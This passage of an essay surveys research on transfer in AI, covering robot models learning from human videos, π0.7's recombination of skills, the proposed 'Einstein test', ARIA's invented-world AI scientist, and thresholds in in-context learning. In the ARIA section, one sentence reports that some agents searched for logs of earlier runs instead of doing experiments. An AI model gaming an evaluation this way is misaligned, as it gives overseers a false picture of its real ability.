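Physical Intelligence, a robotics company in San Francisco, has run an experiment much like the one SIMA 2 lacks. *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) varied the breadth of a robot model's pretraining and measured how much the model could then learn from videos of people. Learning from such videos would be very useful because recording a person doing an hour of housework is much easier than guiding a robot through it.

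The experiment used the company's π0.5 model and had four steps.

1. Pretrain versions of the model on 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the available combinations of scenes and tasks for the target robots. A sixth version had the full set plus data from many other kinds of robot.
2. Record people doing the test tasks with cameras on their heads and wrists. This took 14 hours in total. Software tracked their hands and converted the motion into the format of a robot arm's movements.
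3. Fine-tune one copy of each version on robot data from similar tasks, and another copy on an even mix of that robot data and the human videos.
4. Test both copies on something that only the videos had shown.

In the egg task, for example, the robot data showed how to pick up eggs and put them in cartons, but only the human data showed how to sort them, with white eggs in the left carton and brown eggs in the right.

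The table gives the results for the version with the broadest pretraining. The last column is the transfer gain from the human videos.

| Task | Shown only in human videos | Robot data only | With human videos | Transfer gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putting spices on a rack | The test kitchen | 32% | 71% | 0.57 |
| Tidying a dresser | The test bedroom | 25% | 50% | 0.33 |
| Clearing a table | New objects | 53% | 63% | 0.21 |
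| Sorting eggs | Sorting by colour | 57% | 78% | 0.49 |

Without the videos, the robot put eggs in the cartons more or less at random. In the later conference version of the paper, Kareer and colleagues added a task in which the robot sorts tools into a toolbox and latches the lids. The robot data contained the individual movements, but only the human videos showed them combined in this way. Adding the videos raised the score by 59 percentage points.

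The human videos helped the model both choose the next step and carry it out. In the spice and dresser tasks, one part of the system plans the next step and another part controls the movement. The researchers tried training only one part on the human data. When only the planning part had it, the arm sometimes responded to "pick up the spice bottle" by taking a bottle that was already on the rack's tray. When only the movement part had it, the planning part kept choosing a bottle that the robot had already picked up. The robot did best when both parts were trained on the human data.

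Data from the target robot can still be much more useful than human videos. On the table-clearing task, the model scored 25% with human videos and 65% with data from the target robot, although the two were about equally useful on the egg and dresser tasks. Data from a different robot arm also helped with clearing the table but fell short of the target robot's own data, so human videos seem to work roughly like data from another kind of robot.

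### A threshold or a trend?

The human videos did not help the versions pretrained with 0% or 25% of the diversity. They clearly helped those with 75% and 100%, most of all when the pretraining also covered other robots. Kareer and colleagues conclude that transfer emerges once diversity "grows past a critical threshold". In the appendix, they describe the same results as "a clear upward trend" on every task.

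The trend is better supported than the threshold. Going from 25% to 75% triples the diversity, which is a wide span for a sharp change, and the gains appear at different points on different tasks. On the spice task, the benefit of the videos rose most between 50% and 75%. On the dresser task, the videos gave no benefit up to 50% and may have done harm. The last step also differs from the others because it adds new robot bodies instead of more scenes and tasks.

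Each score comes from only 20 to 40 attempts. For the dresser, where the success rate rose from 25% to 50%, the standard error of the difference is about 10 to 15 percentage points. Six measurements this noisy could fit a sudden step, a smooth S-shaped curve or a nearly straight line.

The scoring can also make a gradual improvement look abrupt. The robot succeeds at the spice task only if all three bottles reach the rack. If its chance with each bottle rises steadily from 50% to 80%, its success rate rises from 13% to 51%. This matters less for the eggs, which the researchers scored one by one. Theoretical work on task diversity gives some reason to expect thresholds, but this experiment has too few data points to locate one.

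The egg task shows that broader pretraining can reduce the amount of new data a model needs to learn a skill. When the model had only robot data, broader pretraining soon stopped improving its sorting, because nothing in that data showed how to sort. With the human videos, its score kept rising as the pretraining became broader. The pretraining had not taught the model to sort eggs, but it allowed the model to learn how from five hours of video. The argument for a decisive milestone depends on this kind of reduction, but here it came only after the company had collected a very large amount of robot data.

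Kareer and colleagues also looked for an explanation in the models' internal activity, using t-SNE, which draws a flat map that places similar patterns close together. With no robot pretraining, the human and robot data formed separate clusters. The clusters overlapped more as pretraining broadened, as if the model had begun to represent "pick up the egg" in the same way for a hand and a gripper. This fits the idea that abstraction makes transfer possible. But t-SNE maps can distort distances, and the overlap might not cause the better performance, even though the two grow together. Steering experiments like those on Walrus would be a stronger test.

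### Can other data replace robot data?

Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence and a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, worked on the human-video study. A few months before it appeared, he argued in the essay *Sporks of AGI* that developers limit what a robot can learn when they use substitutes to avoid collecting data from real robots. These substitutes include simulations, videos of people and hand-held grippers that imitate a robot's hand. Levine compares them to a spork, which serves as both a spoon and a fork but is not very good as either.

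He argues that a substitute can teach a behaviour only if the substitute can show it and the robot can perform it. A person can crack an egg with one hand, for example, but a robot with a two-fingered gripper may need a completely different method. The model must also treat the two settings as alike. If it can tell a human hand from a gripper, it may learn one behaviour for hands and another for grippers, and the robot can't use the first.

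Levine expects this problem to grow as models improve, because a stronger model is better at noticing differences. Developers can hide these differences, for instance by replacing the human arm with a robot arm in every video. But hiding them also removes information, and the main reason to want a strong model is that it can use a lot of subtle information.

The human-video results go against this part of the argument. Broader pretraining brought the model's representations of people and robots closer together, even though the researchers did not edit the videos to hide the hands. A model can apparently tell two bodies apart and still use what they have in common.

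Levine's practical conclusion, that developers should train mainly on real robot data and use other sources as a supplement, holds up better. The videos helped only the models that already had broad robot experience. The researchers also had to design the conversion from hand to robot arm. They couldn't reliably measure how far a hand was open, so the model learned when to open and close its gripper from robot data alone. The people in the videos also repeated set tasks and kept their hands in view, which most people in internet videos don't do.

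Other companies rely more heavily on video. In October 2026, Runway, a company known for video generation, presented the robot model Praxis-1. According to Le Fil Robotique's *Runway présente Praxis-1, un modèle du monde et d'action pour la robotique* (2026), it learns mostly from third-person videos rather than from remote-controlled robots. If Levine is right, Praxis-1 should have trouble with tasks where people and robots need different movements. Walrus's success with the laboratory tank is weak evidence against his argument, because Walrus did not have to act.

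### Laundry on an unfamiliar robot

Physical Intelligence's next main model, π0.7, appeared in April 2026 and has about 5 billion parameters. Ai, Amin and colleagues (*π0.7*, 2026) designed it to learn from far more varied data than earlier models, including failed attempts. Because ordinary imitation would teach a robot to copy the failures, they labelled the training recordings with their speed, their quality on a scale from 1 to 5, and any mistakes. When the robot is in use, the prompt asks for quality 5 and no mistakes. The prompt can also include a picture, generated by a separate image model, of what the scene should look like a few seconds later.

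The most striking test used a pair of UR5e industrial robot arms. The company had recorded people folding laundry with smaller, lighter robots but never with the UR5e. Its arms are heavier and longer, stand at the sides of the table, and are harder to control precisely. With the help of generated pictures, π0.7 folded a T-shirt successfully in 80% of attempts. The operators of the small robots usually tilted the gripper to press the cloth against the table, but π0.7 gripped from straight above, which suits the larger arms.

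For comparison, ten of the company's most experienced operators tried the same task by remote control. They had an average of 375 hours of practice on various robots but had never folded a shirt with the UR5e pair. They succeeded in 80.6% of attempts and completed more of the task on average, 90.9% against 85.6% for π0.7. They made only about 30 attempts, so the human success rate alone has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. These were also first tries with no warm-up, and the operators would probably have improved with an afternoon's practice.

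π0.7's training data included the UR5e pair doing other tasks and other robots folding laundry, so only the combination was new. This resembles GPhyT's success with new combinations of familiar physics. Such transfer is still valuable. A company with 20 kinds of robot and 500 tasks has 10,000 combinations, and a model that can handle the ones missing from its training data saves a great deal of work.

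Results from earlier models suggest that this ability grew gradually, with each new model handling somewhat larger differences between robots. On a table-setting task, for which the company had data from several robots, π0.5, π0.6 and π0.7 all transferred well to another robot. On tasks that required transfer from the large UR5e pair to a smaller robot, π0.5 did much worse, but π0.6 still did well. π0.7 did clearly better than the other two at putting shirts in a bag with a single UR5e arm after training on recordings of small two-armed robots.

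### Recombining old skills

Ai and colleagues also tested π0.7 on tasks for which they had deliberately collected no data. It could scoop rice into a cooker, spin a desk fan and wipe a pair of headphones with no further training. It generally succeeded 60–80% of the time on unseen tasks or unseen combinations of task and robot, and often more than 90% of the time on familiar tasks. This is impressive for a first attempt, but a household robot with a 70% success rate would fail at about three in ten new chores.

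Researchers tested whether π0.7 could follow instructions that contradicted its training data. In that data, robots clearing a table always put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub. When told to do the reverse, π0.7 followed the instruction much better than earlier models did. A system that only replayed familiar scenes would have cleared the table in the usual way.

Longer tasks needed human help. Physical Intelligence's announcement *π0.7* (2026) describes a test in which the model of that name was asked to load a sweet potato into an air fryer. The robot made a few false starts and did part of the job, but it did much better when a person talked it through each step. The researchers then trained a second model on these spoken instructions so that it could give them instead. With that model, the robot could do the task about as well as with a human coach, and nobody had to operate its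 arms to teach it.

The coach supplied the plan, however. Lucy Shi, one of the researchers, said in an interview reproduced in BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup* that an early version of the air fryer experiment succeeded 5% of the time. After the team spent about half an hour improving its explanation of the task, the rate rose to 95%. The model's weights had not changed, so it must already have had the skills, but it needed a person to work out how to combine them.

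It is also unclear how new these tasks were. After a long search, the company found two recordings in which a robot pushed an air fryer closed, along with some related footage in a public dataset. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that their dataset is too large to be sure which tasks are unseen. They suspect that the model mostly remixes familiar pieces, and they regard this as the essence of generalization. They are probably right that the difference hardly matters to a customer who wants a sweet potato. It matters more for general intelligence, because remixing can't supply a piece that is missing from the training data.

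A better-controlled test compared two models trained on equal amounts of data. One was trained without a random 20% of the robot data, and the other without the most varied 20%. The second model did much worse on unseen tasks. This agrees with the human-video study and shows that the benefit came from the variety of the data, not just the quantity.

Levine told the interviewer that once a model starts to remix what it has learned, its capabilities are "going up more than linearly with the amount of data". If he is right, each additional hour of recording would improve the model more than the last. The published experiments don't establish this. The test of varied data compared only two mixtures, and the main test with four amounts of data used laundry folding, which the model had already practised. To support the claim, the company would need to plot success on unseen tasks against many amounts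 of training data.

### Later results from 2026

In August 2026, the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园 described a test of a model called Gen1.5 in *Gen1.5 模型带来重要进展*. Researchers taught a robot to sweep blocks into a bowl with a brush, then replaced the brush with a banana. The robot laid the banana flat against the table and swept with it. It had apparently learned something about sweeping that did not depend on the brush, though one demonstration cannot show how reliably it would sweep with other objects.

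In October, Physical Intelligence opened its latest models to outside companies. *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes a service in which customers upload recordings from their own robots and fine-tune a model on them. The company reports that its newest model needs less data for this than earlier ones, so pretraining has reduced, but not eliminated, the data customers must supply for each new job.

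Company demonstrations are hard to compare because each team chooses its own tasks. RoboDojo-Sim, a leaderboard for robot models, provides a common test. A model from the company Manifold AI took first place around the start of December with an average success rate of 36.05%, ahead of entries from NVIDIA and OpenAI, according to the Chinese news site 环球网 (*Manifold AI流形空间登顶RoboDojo主榜 物理AI加速走向产线*, 2026).

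## Can reasoning learned in one field reach a new field or a new theory?

The robot model π0.7 did new chores mostly by recombining pieces of old ones. A language model does something similar when it applies a habit from mathematics, such as checking units or working backwards from the goal, to a question in biology. Developing a new scientific theory is harder because it may need an idea that nobody has yet written down.

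### Training on one problem

In *One Sample to Rule Them All*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on a single problem and then tested it in many subjects. The model was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that had only been pretrained. They used reinforcement learning, in four steps.

1. Fill each training batch with 128 copies of the same problem.
2. Have the model write 16 answers to each copy.
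3. Give an answer a reward of 1 if its final result matches the answer key and 0 if not, then adjust the weights so that answers with above-average rewards become more likely.
4. Repeat for 140 steps, which makes about 287,000 attempts at one problem.

Other language models, including OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote the most successful problem. They produced about 500 candidates that combined physics, chemistry and biology, and the researchers kept the one that needed the widest range of mathematical skills. The problem describes a short piece of DNA with 30 hydrogen bonds between its two strands. The solver must calculate how many photons of violet light carry enough energy to break them all.

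The table gives the percentage of test questions that the model answered correctly.

| Treatment | Mathematics | Physics | Chemistry | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.4 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 5.1 |
| One prealgebra problem in the prompt, no training | 22.3 | 11.2 | 9.4 | 40.3 |
| Training on that prealgebra problem | 38.0 | 17.4 | 12.2 | 51.7 |
| Training on the DNA problem | 38.3 | 20.6 | 15.7 | 54.2 |
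| Training on 8,000 mathematics problems | 37.2 | 12.8 | 10.0 | 31.4 |

Training on the DNA problem cut the error rate in biology from 94.9% to 45.8%, a transfer gain of 0.52. In physics the gain was only 0.17, and the model still got about four in five questions wrong. Training on the best single mathematics problems beat training on the set of 8,000 by an average of 14.5 percentage points in the half of the subjects least similar to mathematics, compared with 7.7 points in the other half.

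Li and colleagues suggest that the training may improve basic reasoning and not just knowledge of one subject. But most of the improvement in biology seems to come from ability that the model already had from pretraining but wasn't using. Putting the prealgebra problem in the prompt, with no training, raised the score about three quarters as much as training on it did. The original score of 5.1% was also too low to reflect the model's knowledge. Most of the biology questions were multiple choice with four to ten options, so guessing would have scored at least 10%. The model probably often failed to give a readable answer.

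Training on a geometry problem raised the biology score to 55.1%, the highest in the study, but lowered the mathematics score from 20.4% to 15.5%, so the biology gain can't have come from better mathematics.

The answer key to the DNA problem also appears to be wrong. Breaking 30 bonds takes 9.963 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, and two photons supply 9.939 × 10⁻¹⁹, which is 0.25% too little. The instructions are to treat every value as exact, so the answer should be three photons, but the model was rewarded for answering two. It can hardly have learned much science from this, and more likely learned to work through a problem step by step and put an answer in the right place.

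The results in mathematics are less clear. The example in the prompt added only 1.9 points, while training added 17.6, so training did something the example could not. It may have made the model use good methods more often without teaching it new ones. Researchers could test this by sampling many answers from the untrained model and checking whether they already include correct solutions to the same questions.

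The argument for a decisive milestone requires models to learn from little training, and a single problem is very little. But the model had already learned the biology during pretraining. Ho, whose polymathic hypothesis is about transfer between sciences, wrote in 2026 that the promise of a general scientific model capable of such transfer "remains unfulfilled".

### The Einstein test

Biology is in every large collection of web text, so such a study cannot show whether a model could reach a theory absent from its training data. In February 2026, at an AI summit in New Delhi, Hassabis proposed training a language model only on what people knew up to 1911, then seeing whether it arrives at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. That theory explains gravity as the curving of space and time by matter and energy. Hassabis thinks this could test the abilities of a general AI, according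 to *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), which draws on an article in *Nature*.

An ordinary model has been trained on thousands of explanations of general relativity, so a correct derivation is weak evidence that it can discover new theories. A model trained on no text from after 1911 would have no explanation to recall. In *The Einstein Test*, Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues (2026) propose the same kind of test for known scientific breakthroughs in general.

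In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues try to rule out recall without training a new model. They remove the field's own terms from landmark discoveries and present what remains as a puzzle. A model might still recognize a famous idea without its name.

One objection to Hassabis's test is that too little old text survives. Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford, who trained a model on text from before 1931, estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens. They think this would be enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT, which is far behind the models of late 2026. The test's 1911 cut-off leaves less text, and much of the relevant physics is in German. If the model failed, nobody could tell whether language models in general lack the ability or this one was too weak.

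A 1911 cut-off also leaves part of the answer in the training data. Einstein realized in 1907 that acceleration mimics gravity, and he had published the idea by 1911. A model trained on everything up to that year could have learned the central physical insight and would mainly have to find the mathematics for it. A cut-off at the end of 1906 would be a harder test.

General relativity is also only one discovery, and the examiner already knows the theory. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing something like it by accident. After 1,000 attempts, the chance of at least one lucky answer is 63%. An examiner in 2026 would recognize that answer immediately, but a physicist in 1911 would have had no reason to prefer it to the other 999. A fair test would make the model choose its own best answer. Failure would also be hard to interpret, because AGI in the sense used here requires only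 median human ability, and nearly every physicist of 1911 would have failed too.

### Two models with old libraries

Michael Hla, an independent AI researcher, has tried a version of the test. Hla trained Machina Mirabilis, a model with 3.3 billion parameters, on about 22 billion tokens of pre-1900 text to see whether it could arrive at quantum mechanics, special relativity and general relativity.

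The prompts described evidence such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. Einstein explained this in 1905 by treating light as packets of energy. 张 reports that the model once proposed that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea. It usually failed, and it tended to imitate the phrasing of old physics texts without understanding how the phenomena were related.

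Even the near miss needs some caution. Newton had already argued that light consists of small particles, so the model could have found something like this in its training text. What made Einstein's proposal useful was a formula:

energy of a packet = h × frequency

Here h is a constant. The formula explains why violet light can free electrons from a metal when much brighter red light cannot. A remark about pulses does not explain this until someone connects a pulse's energy to the light's colour.

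Hla also gave the model the lift thought experiment, in which a person in a closed lift can't tell whether gravity or acceleration is pressing them to the floor. Einstein thought of this link between gravity and acceleration years after the model's cut-off. It was one of the hardest steps towards general relativity, so success with this hint would have shown much less than success without it.

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a larger model, with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, about 12 times as much as Hla used. Its training text runs to 15 years after general relativity, so it can't be used for Hassabis's test. They suggest later targets, such as Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computing machines, but report no attempt at these either.

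Their work mainly shows how difficult it is to build such a model. Old books exist only on paper, and scanning software makes mistakes. With the same amount of computing, a model trained on raw scans reached only 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. Newer scanning software makes fewer errors but sometimes inserts modern facts.

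Later knowledge also gets in through misdated documents and modern editors' introductions to old books. Talkie has learned some details about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. Since text about 15 years of later history got through the filter, a paragraph about curved space could have too. Talkie's conversation training may also have leaked later knowledge, because modern Claude models judged its answers and took part in its practice conversations.

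Levine and colleagues also tested transfer by showing models with the 1930 cut-off a few short programs in Python, a language from the 1990s, and asking for new ones. Each model had 100 attempts at every problem. In one problem, the prompt included a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places along the alphabet, and talkie wrote the function that decodes it. It had to change only one character, a plus sign to a minus sign, but it apparently understood that decoding reverses encoding. All the correct programs were this simple or simpler. The old-text models did far worse than models of the same design trained on the web, though they improved slowly and steadily with scale.

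### Can language models make the leap?

*LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) gives a reason to expect LLMs to fail the Einstein test. Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, starts from a sketch in one of Einstein's letters. In the sketch, a scientist jumps from experience to a set of axioms, deduces consequences from them and checks those consequences against experience. Zahavy distinguishes three kinds of inference.

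- Deduction goes from a rule and a case to a result. Rain makes the street wet, and it is raining, so the street is wet.
- Induction goes from many cases and results to a rule. The street has been wet every time it rained, so rain makes the street wet.
- Abduction goes from a surprising result to an explanation. The street is wet under a clear sky, so perhaps a water pipe has burst.

According to Zahavy, language models have mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction, but are "structurally incapable" of the abductive leap to new axioms.

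He argues that induction could not have produced general relativity, because there was almost nothing to learn from. Newton's theory was extremely accurate. Its one known failure was in Mercury's orbit, which turns 43 arcseconds a century (about a hundredth of a degree) faster than the theory predicts. Astronomers blamed an undiscovered planet, which they named Vulcan. A model trained to reduce its prediction errors would have found hardly any to reduce, and it might well have proposed an extra planet, as the astronomers did.

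Adding a planet was a reasonable idea, though. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers assumed that an unknown planet was pulling on it, and in 1846 they found Neptune. The same reasoning failed for Mercury, but astronomers could not have known that from the data they had at the time.

Zahavy is much more optimistic about deduction. In 1913 Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann rejected an expression for curvature that was very close to the final one, because they wrongly believed it did not reduce to Newton's law when gravity is weak. Einstein took two years to correct the mistake. Zahavy thinks a current model given Einstein's physical assumptions could plausibly derive general relativity, and could find such errors by dropping the assumptions one at a time. He also thinks a model could have detected the conflict between Newton's absolute time and the constant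 speed of light.

These concessions weaken his conclusion. If deduction comes to take little compute, a program could propose thousands of sets of axioms, work out what each implies for Mercury's orbit and keep those that give 43 arcseconds. A crude search might then replace the leap. But a search can find only what its generator can propose, and few physicists in 1907 would have proposed curved space. Zahavy expects the missing ideas to come from world models that can run physically consistent thought experiments, as Einstein did when he imagined how a falling person would feel. Current video models score low on IntPhys 2 and are not yet good enough for this. His paper contains no experiment, so the claim of structural incapacity is a conjecture.

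### Finding the rules of an invented world

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, has tested the related doubt that models can find only simple variations on rules they have already seen. ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) describes five virtual worlds, one each for chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal relationships. Each world has about five hidden rules that differ from Earth's, and three to six fictitious instruments for acting on the world or measuring it. Textbook knowledge is therefore of little use, and ARIA keeps the rules secret to keep them out of later training data.

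The system, called Albert, gives several roles to one language model. An explorer takes the first measurements. A theorist then proposes several hypotheses with experiments to test them, a director picks one, and a technician carries it out. The cycle repeats until the director decides the theory is complete or 24 hours have passed.

With OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Albert found all five chemistry rules and all but one of the causal relationships. With Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, it found every causal relationship but only two chemistry rules. Neither model found more than three of the five rules in ecology, genetics or physics, and every model missed some of the same rules. ARIA saw a large improvement over models from the previous six months.

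The scoring was generous. ARIA did not penalize wrong rules, and it counted only the best of three runs in each world. If a model has a 50% chance of finding each of five rules, it finds 2.5 in an average run, but the best of three runs averages 3.4. In early runs, some agents looked for the logs of previous attempts instead of doing experiments, so ARIA then isolated the runs from one another.

Even so, the chemistry result is evidence against the view that models can only recall. It also contrasts with GPT-5.5's result on PhysMind, where the model did no better than guessing when it had to infer a hidden mechanical property from video. Albert received instrument readings instead of images and could choose its own experiments. A model that cannot infer a rule from observation alone may be able to infer it by running experiments.

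The invented worlds are still much easier than the one Einstein faced. Albert started with the information that there were rules to find, and it had instruments that could reveal them. People also wrote the rules, so the rules probably use concepts people already have. ARIA raises the related concern that worlds built with help from models may suit those models.

### Proofs that nobody had found

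In the autumn of 2026, AI systems made discoveries that could not have been in their training data, because nobody had known them before. The most surprising concerned 3-SAT, a type of logic puzzle. The puzzle has n statements, each either true or false, and a list of conditions that each involve up to three of them. The solver must find a combination of true and false statements that satisfies every condition. Trying all combinations takes up to 2ⁿ steps. Computer scientists had long worked on the assumption, known as the Exponential Time Hypothesis, that even the best possible method takes time that grows exponentially with n.

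OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis in October. Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026). An internal Claude model had found the core of the algorithm without human input. In 2^o(n), the exponent becomes an ever smaller fraction of n as the puzzles grow. If the exponent were, hypothetically, the square root of n, a puzzle with 10,000 statements would need 2¹⁰⁰ steps instead of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow noted in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that a computer had checked the proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

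A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, appeared in November. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, limits how far the number of primes up to any point can differ from a smooth estimate.

These results show that language models can produce knowledge that is not in their training data, and that they can do it against expert opinion, since many results in computer science had relied on the hypothesis that was disproved. The common criticism that models cannot go "against the canon", which ARIA had mentioned, no longer holds, at least in mathematics.

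Zahavy could classify all of this as deduction, because the axioms of mathematics did not change. But hard proofs often require new concepts. In May 2026 an AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to 张, Sendhil Mullainathan, one of the researchers behind the orbit experiments, told *Nature* that this was real conceptual progress because the AI had introduced some small new abstractions. He added that it had still combined ideas from the existing literature and had not made a leap like Einstein's.

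### From new proofs to new physics

Models have also become very good at the parts of physics that resemble mathematics. A team at Yale University and elsewhere examined 250 answers that standard physics tests had marked wrong and found only 12 real physics errors. After the team repaired the faulty questions, scores that had been as low as 30% rose to as much as 94%, according to The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (2026).

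Unpublished problems rule out recall more reliably. Suvrat Raju, a theoretical physicist in Bengaluru, and a colleague collected small research results that other physicists had never published, each about a day's work for a leading expert. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) reports that the best models solved about 60% of them in September, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved nearly 90% soon afterwards.

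In all these cases a person had chosen the question. The same was true in February 2026, when a model found a short formula for a quantity that physicists use to calculate how particles interact. The work's main discovery, that the quantity was not zero, was separate from the formula. Anthropic (2026) summarized the pattern as "humans identify the problem, models simplify and generalize".

A new theory in physics also has to be checked against observation. In 1913 the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström published a theory of gravity that agreed with special relativity and reduced to Newton's law when gravity is weak. A proof checker would have found nothing wrong with its mathematics. But in Nordström's theory the Sun does not bend starlight, while in Einstein's, starlight grazing the Sun's edge is bent by 1.75 arcseconds. Astronomers had to wait for the solar eclipse of 1919 to measure the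 difference.

An AI working on 3-SAT can test an idea within seconds and try again thousands of times, while a physicist may have only one eclipse in which to test a theory. This is an extreme case of the gap between checkable and open-ended tasks that Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan described in November 2026. Because of this difference, success in mathematics is weak evidence that AI can solve quantum gravity, the search for a theory that unites general relativity with quantum mechanics. Quantum gravity's effects should become strong at energies roughly a million billion times higher than those in the largest particle collider. In *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics*, Farmer (2026) objects to the expectation that AI must solve physics next because it has solved mathematics.

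The gap is narrower where physicists already have data that no theory explains well. Nordström's theory also gave the wrong value for the precession of Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had measured decades earlier. An AI that checked its ideas against old observations could have rejected the theory in 1913 without waiting for an eclipse.

This suggests a version of the Einstein test that needs no old library. Two ways of measuring how fast the universe is expanding have long given different results, about 67 and 73 kilometres per second per megaparsec (a megaparsec is about 3.3 million light years). Researchers could give several AI systems all the published data and have each one commit to a single explanation, with predictions for measurements that telescopes have yet to make. If the cause turned out to be a faulty calibration instead of new physics, a system that correctly identified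 the fault would also pass, since it would have been right not to propose a new theory.

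## Does transfer appear suddenly or by degrees?

To find out whether transfer has a threshold, researchers train many models that differ in only one quantity, such as the number of training tasks, and test each model on new tasks. This is practical mainly for very small models and simple problems. Thresholds exist in those cases, and researchers have worked out fairly precisely what causes them.

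### A threshold in the number of tasks

Suppose many shops sell the same 100 products but set different prices. A model sees several baskets from one shop with their total bills, and must predict the bill for another basket. Its weights stay fixed during the task, so it has to use in-context learning. It can recognize the shop from its training data and recall the prices, or it can work out the prices from the baskets. Only the second method works for a shop that wasn't in the training data.

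Lu, Letey and colleagues (2025), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, studied a mathematical version of this problem. Every example follows

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + noise

In terms of shops, the x's are the quantities in a basket, the w's are the prices and y is the bill. The sum has d terms, one for each product, and a task is one list of prices. The researchers analysed a model with linear attention, a simplified form of the mechanism with which a transformer compares the items in its input. They trained it on k randomly chosen tasks, then subtracted its error on those tasks from its error on new ones. If the model has plenty of training data, long prompts and almost no noise, the result is

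gap = 1 − k/d when k is less than d, and 0 when k is greater

On this scale, always predicting the average bill gives an error of 1. With 100 products, training on 50 shops leaves a gap of 0.5, training on 90 leaves a gap of 0.1, and training on more than 100 leaves no gap.

The transition comes at k/d = 1 because d prices can vary in d independent ways, and k price lists can cover at most k of them. When there are 100 prices, 50 lists cover only 50 of these ways, so a model trained on them learns to leave the other 50 out of its calculation and misses about half of the variation in a new shop. A set of 100 random lists covers all 100 ways.

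A graph of the gap therefore has a corner at k/d = 1 but no sudden drop. Each extra shop up to the hundredth narrows the gap by the same amount, and further shops have no effect. With shorter prompts, the corner becomes a smooth bend.

A learner that memorizes, and so can only compare a new shop with the shops it knows, needs exponentially more training shops as the number of products, d, grows. If 10 products required 1,000 shops, 20 products would require about a million. For the same doubling, the model that works out prices would need only twice as many shops, though its prompts would be twice as long and it would need four times as many training examples. This counts against coverage as a route to general intelligence, at least where tasks can vary in many independent ways.

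Lu and colleagues also trained small but complete transformers with d set to 20, 40 and 80. The transition depended on k/d in the same way but occurred at a value somewhat below 1, so these more powerful networks seem to need fewer tasks.

### Speed or capacity?

Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization During In-Context Learning*, found that the threshold in a simple labelling problem has a cause other than the network running out of room to memorize its training tasks. Running out of room is a possible explanation because a network that can memorize every task already gets the right answers, so it has no obvious reason to learn a general method.

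Each prompt lists 100 items with labels of +1 or −1, then repeats one of the items without its label. The network can supply the missing label by storing every item's label in its weights or by finding the earlier copy of the item in the prompt. It stored the labels when the training data had fewer than about 10,000 different items, and learned to look them up when there were more. Yet the part of the network that stores labels could memorize 50,000 of them when trained separately, so a lack of capacity does not explain the switch.

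Which method the network ends up using depends on which it learns first, because the first removes most of the errors and leaves the other little to learn from. Learning to look up a label takes about the same time regardless of the number of items. The time needed to store the labels grows roughly as the number of items to the power 0.7, so ten times as many items take about five times as long. The lookup method takes longer to learn when prompts are longer, so Nguyen and Reddy predicted that the threshold would grow as the prompt length to the power 1.43, and they measured an exponent of 1.41.

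Close to the threshold, the result varied between runs. In about 250 runs with 9,666 items and different random starting weights, the network usually either learned the lookup method fairly quickly or never learned it.

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found that speed and capacity each produce a separate threshold. Their training sequences use ten symbols, and each sequence follows one of K random rules that set the probability of the next symbol given the current one. With fewer than about 94 rules, the network memorizes them and fails on sequences that follow new ones. With more, it first learns a general method of counting which symbols followed the current one earlier in the sequence. But if there are fewer than about 7,000 rules, long training makes it memorize them and lose the general method. Above that number,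 it apparently keeps the general method permanently.

The threshold at 94 depends on which of the two methods the network learns faster. When the researchers slowed the learning of the general method, the threshold roughly doubled. When they sped up memorization by telling the network which rule was in use, it rose about tenfold. The threshold at 7,000 probably reflects the network's capacity, because removing one layer from the memorizing part of a simplified network lowered it by a factor of ten. The 7,000 figure is an extrapolation. The general method's lifetime grows roughly as 1/(7,000 − K)², where K is the number of rules, so it should last about 36 times as long with 6,000 rules as with 1,000. A different estimation method puts the limit near 5,000.

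More training can therefore destroy transfer as well as create it. A developer who tested the network partway through training on 1,000 rules might find that it handled new rules well and announce a milestone that the fully trained network would no longer meet.

The general method also appears abruptly during training. It depends on how strongly the network's first layer links each symbol to the one before it, and on how strongly the second layer picks out earlier occurrences of the current symbol. Gibson and colleagues found that slight regularities in the data make both links grow steadily from the start. The links barely affect the predictions while they are weak, but once they are strong enough, the error suddenly collapses. Measuring the links would have given plenty of warning of this collapse, even though the error showed almost no sign of it beforehand.

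### From toy problems to real domains

In all these experiments, the new tasks belong to the same family as the old ones. A new shop sells the same products, and a new rule uses the same ten symbols. This is the narrowest of the five gaps, new cases under one law. None of the thresholds measures transfer between fields, such as from shopping to chemistry.

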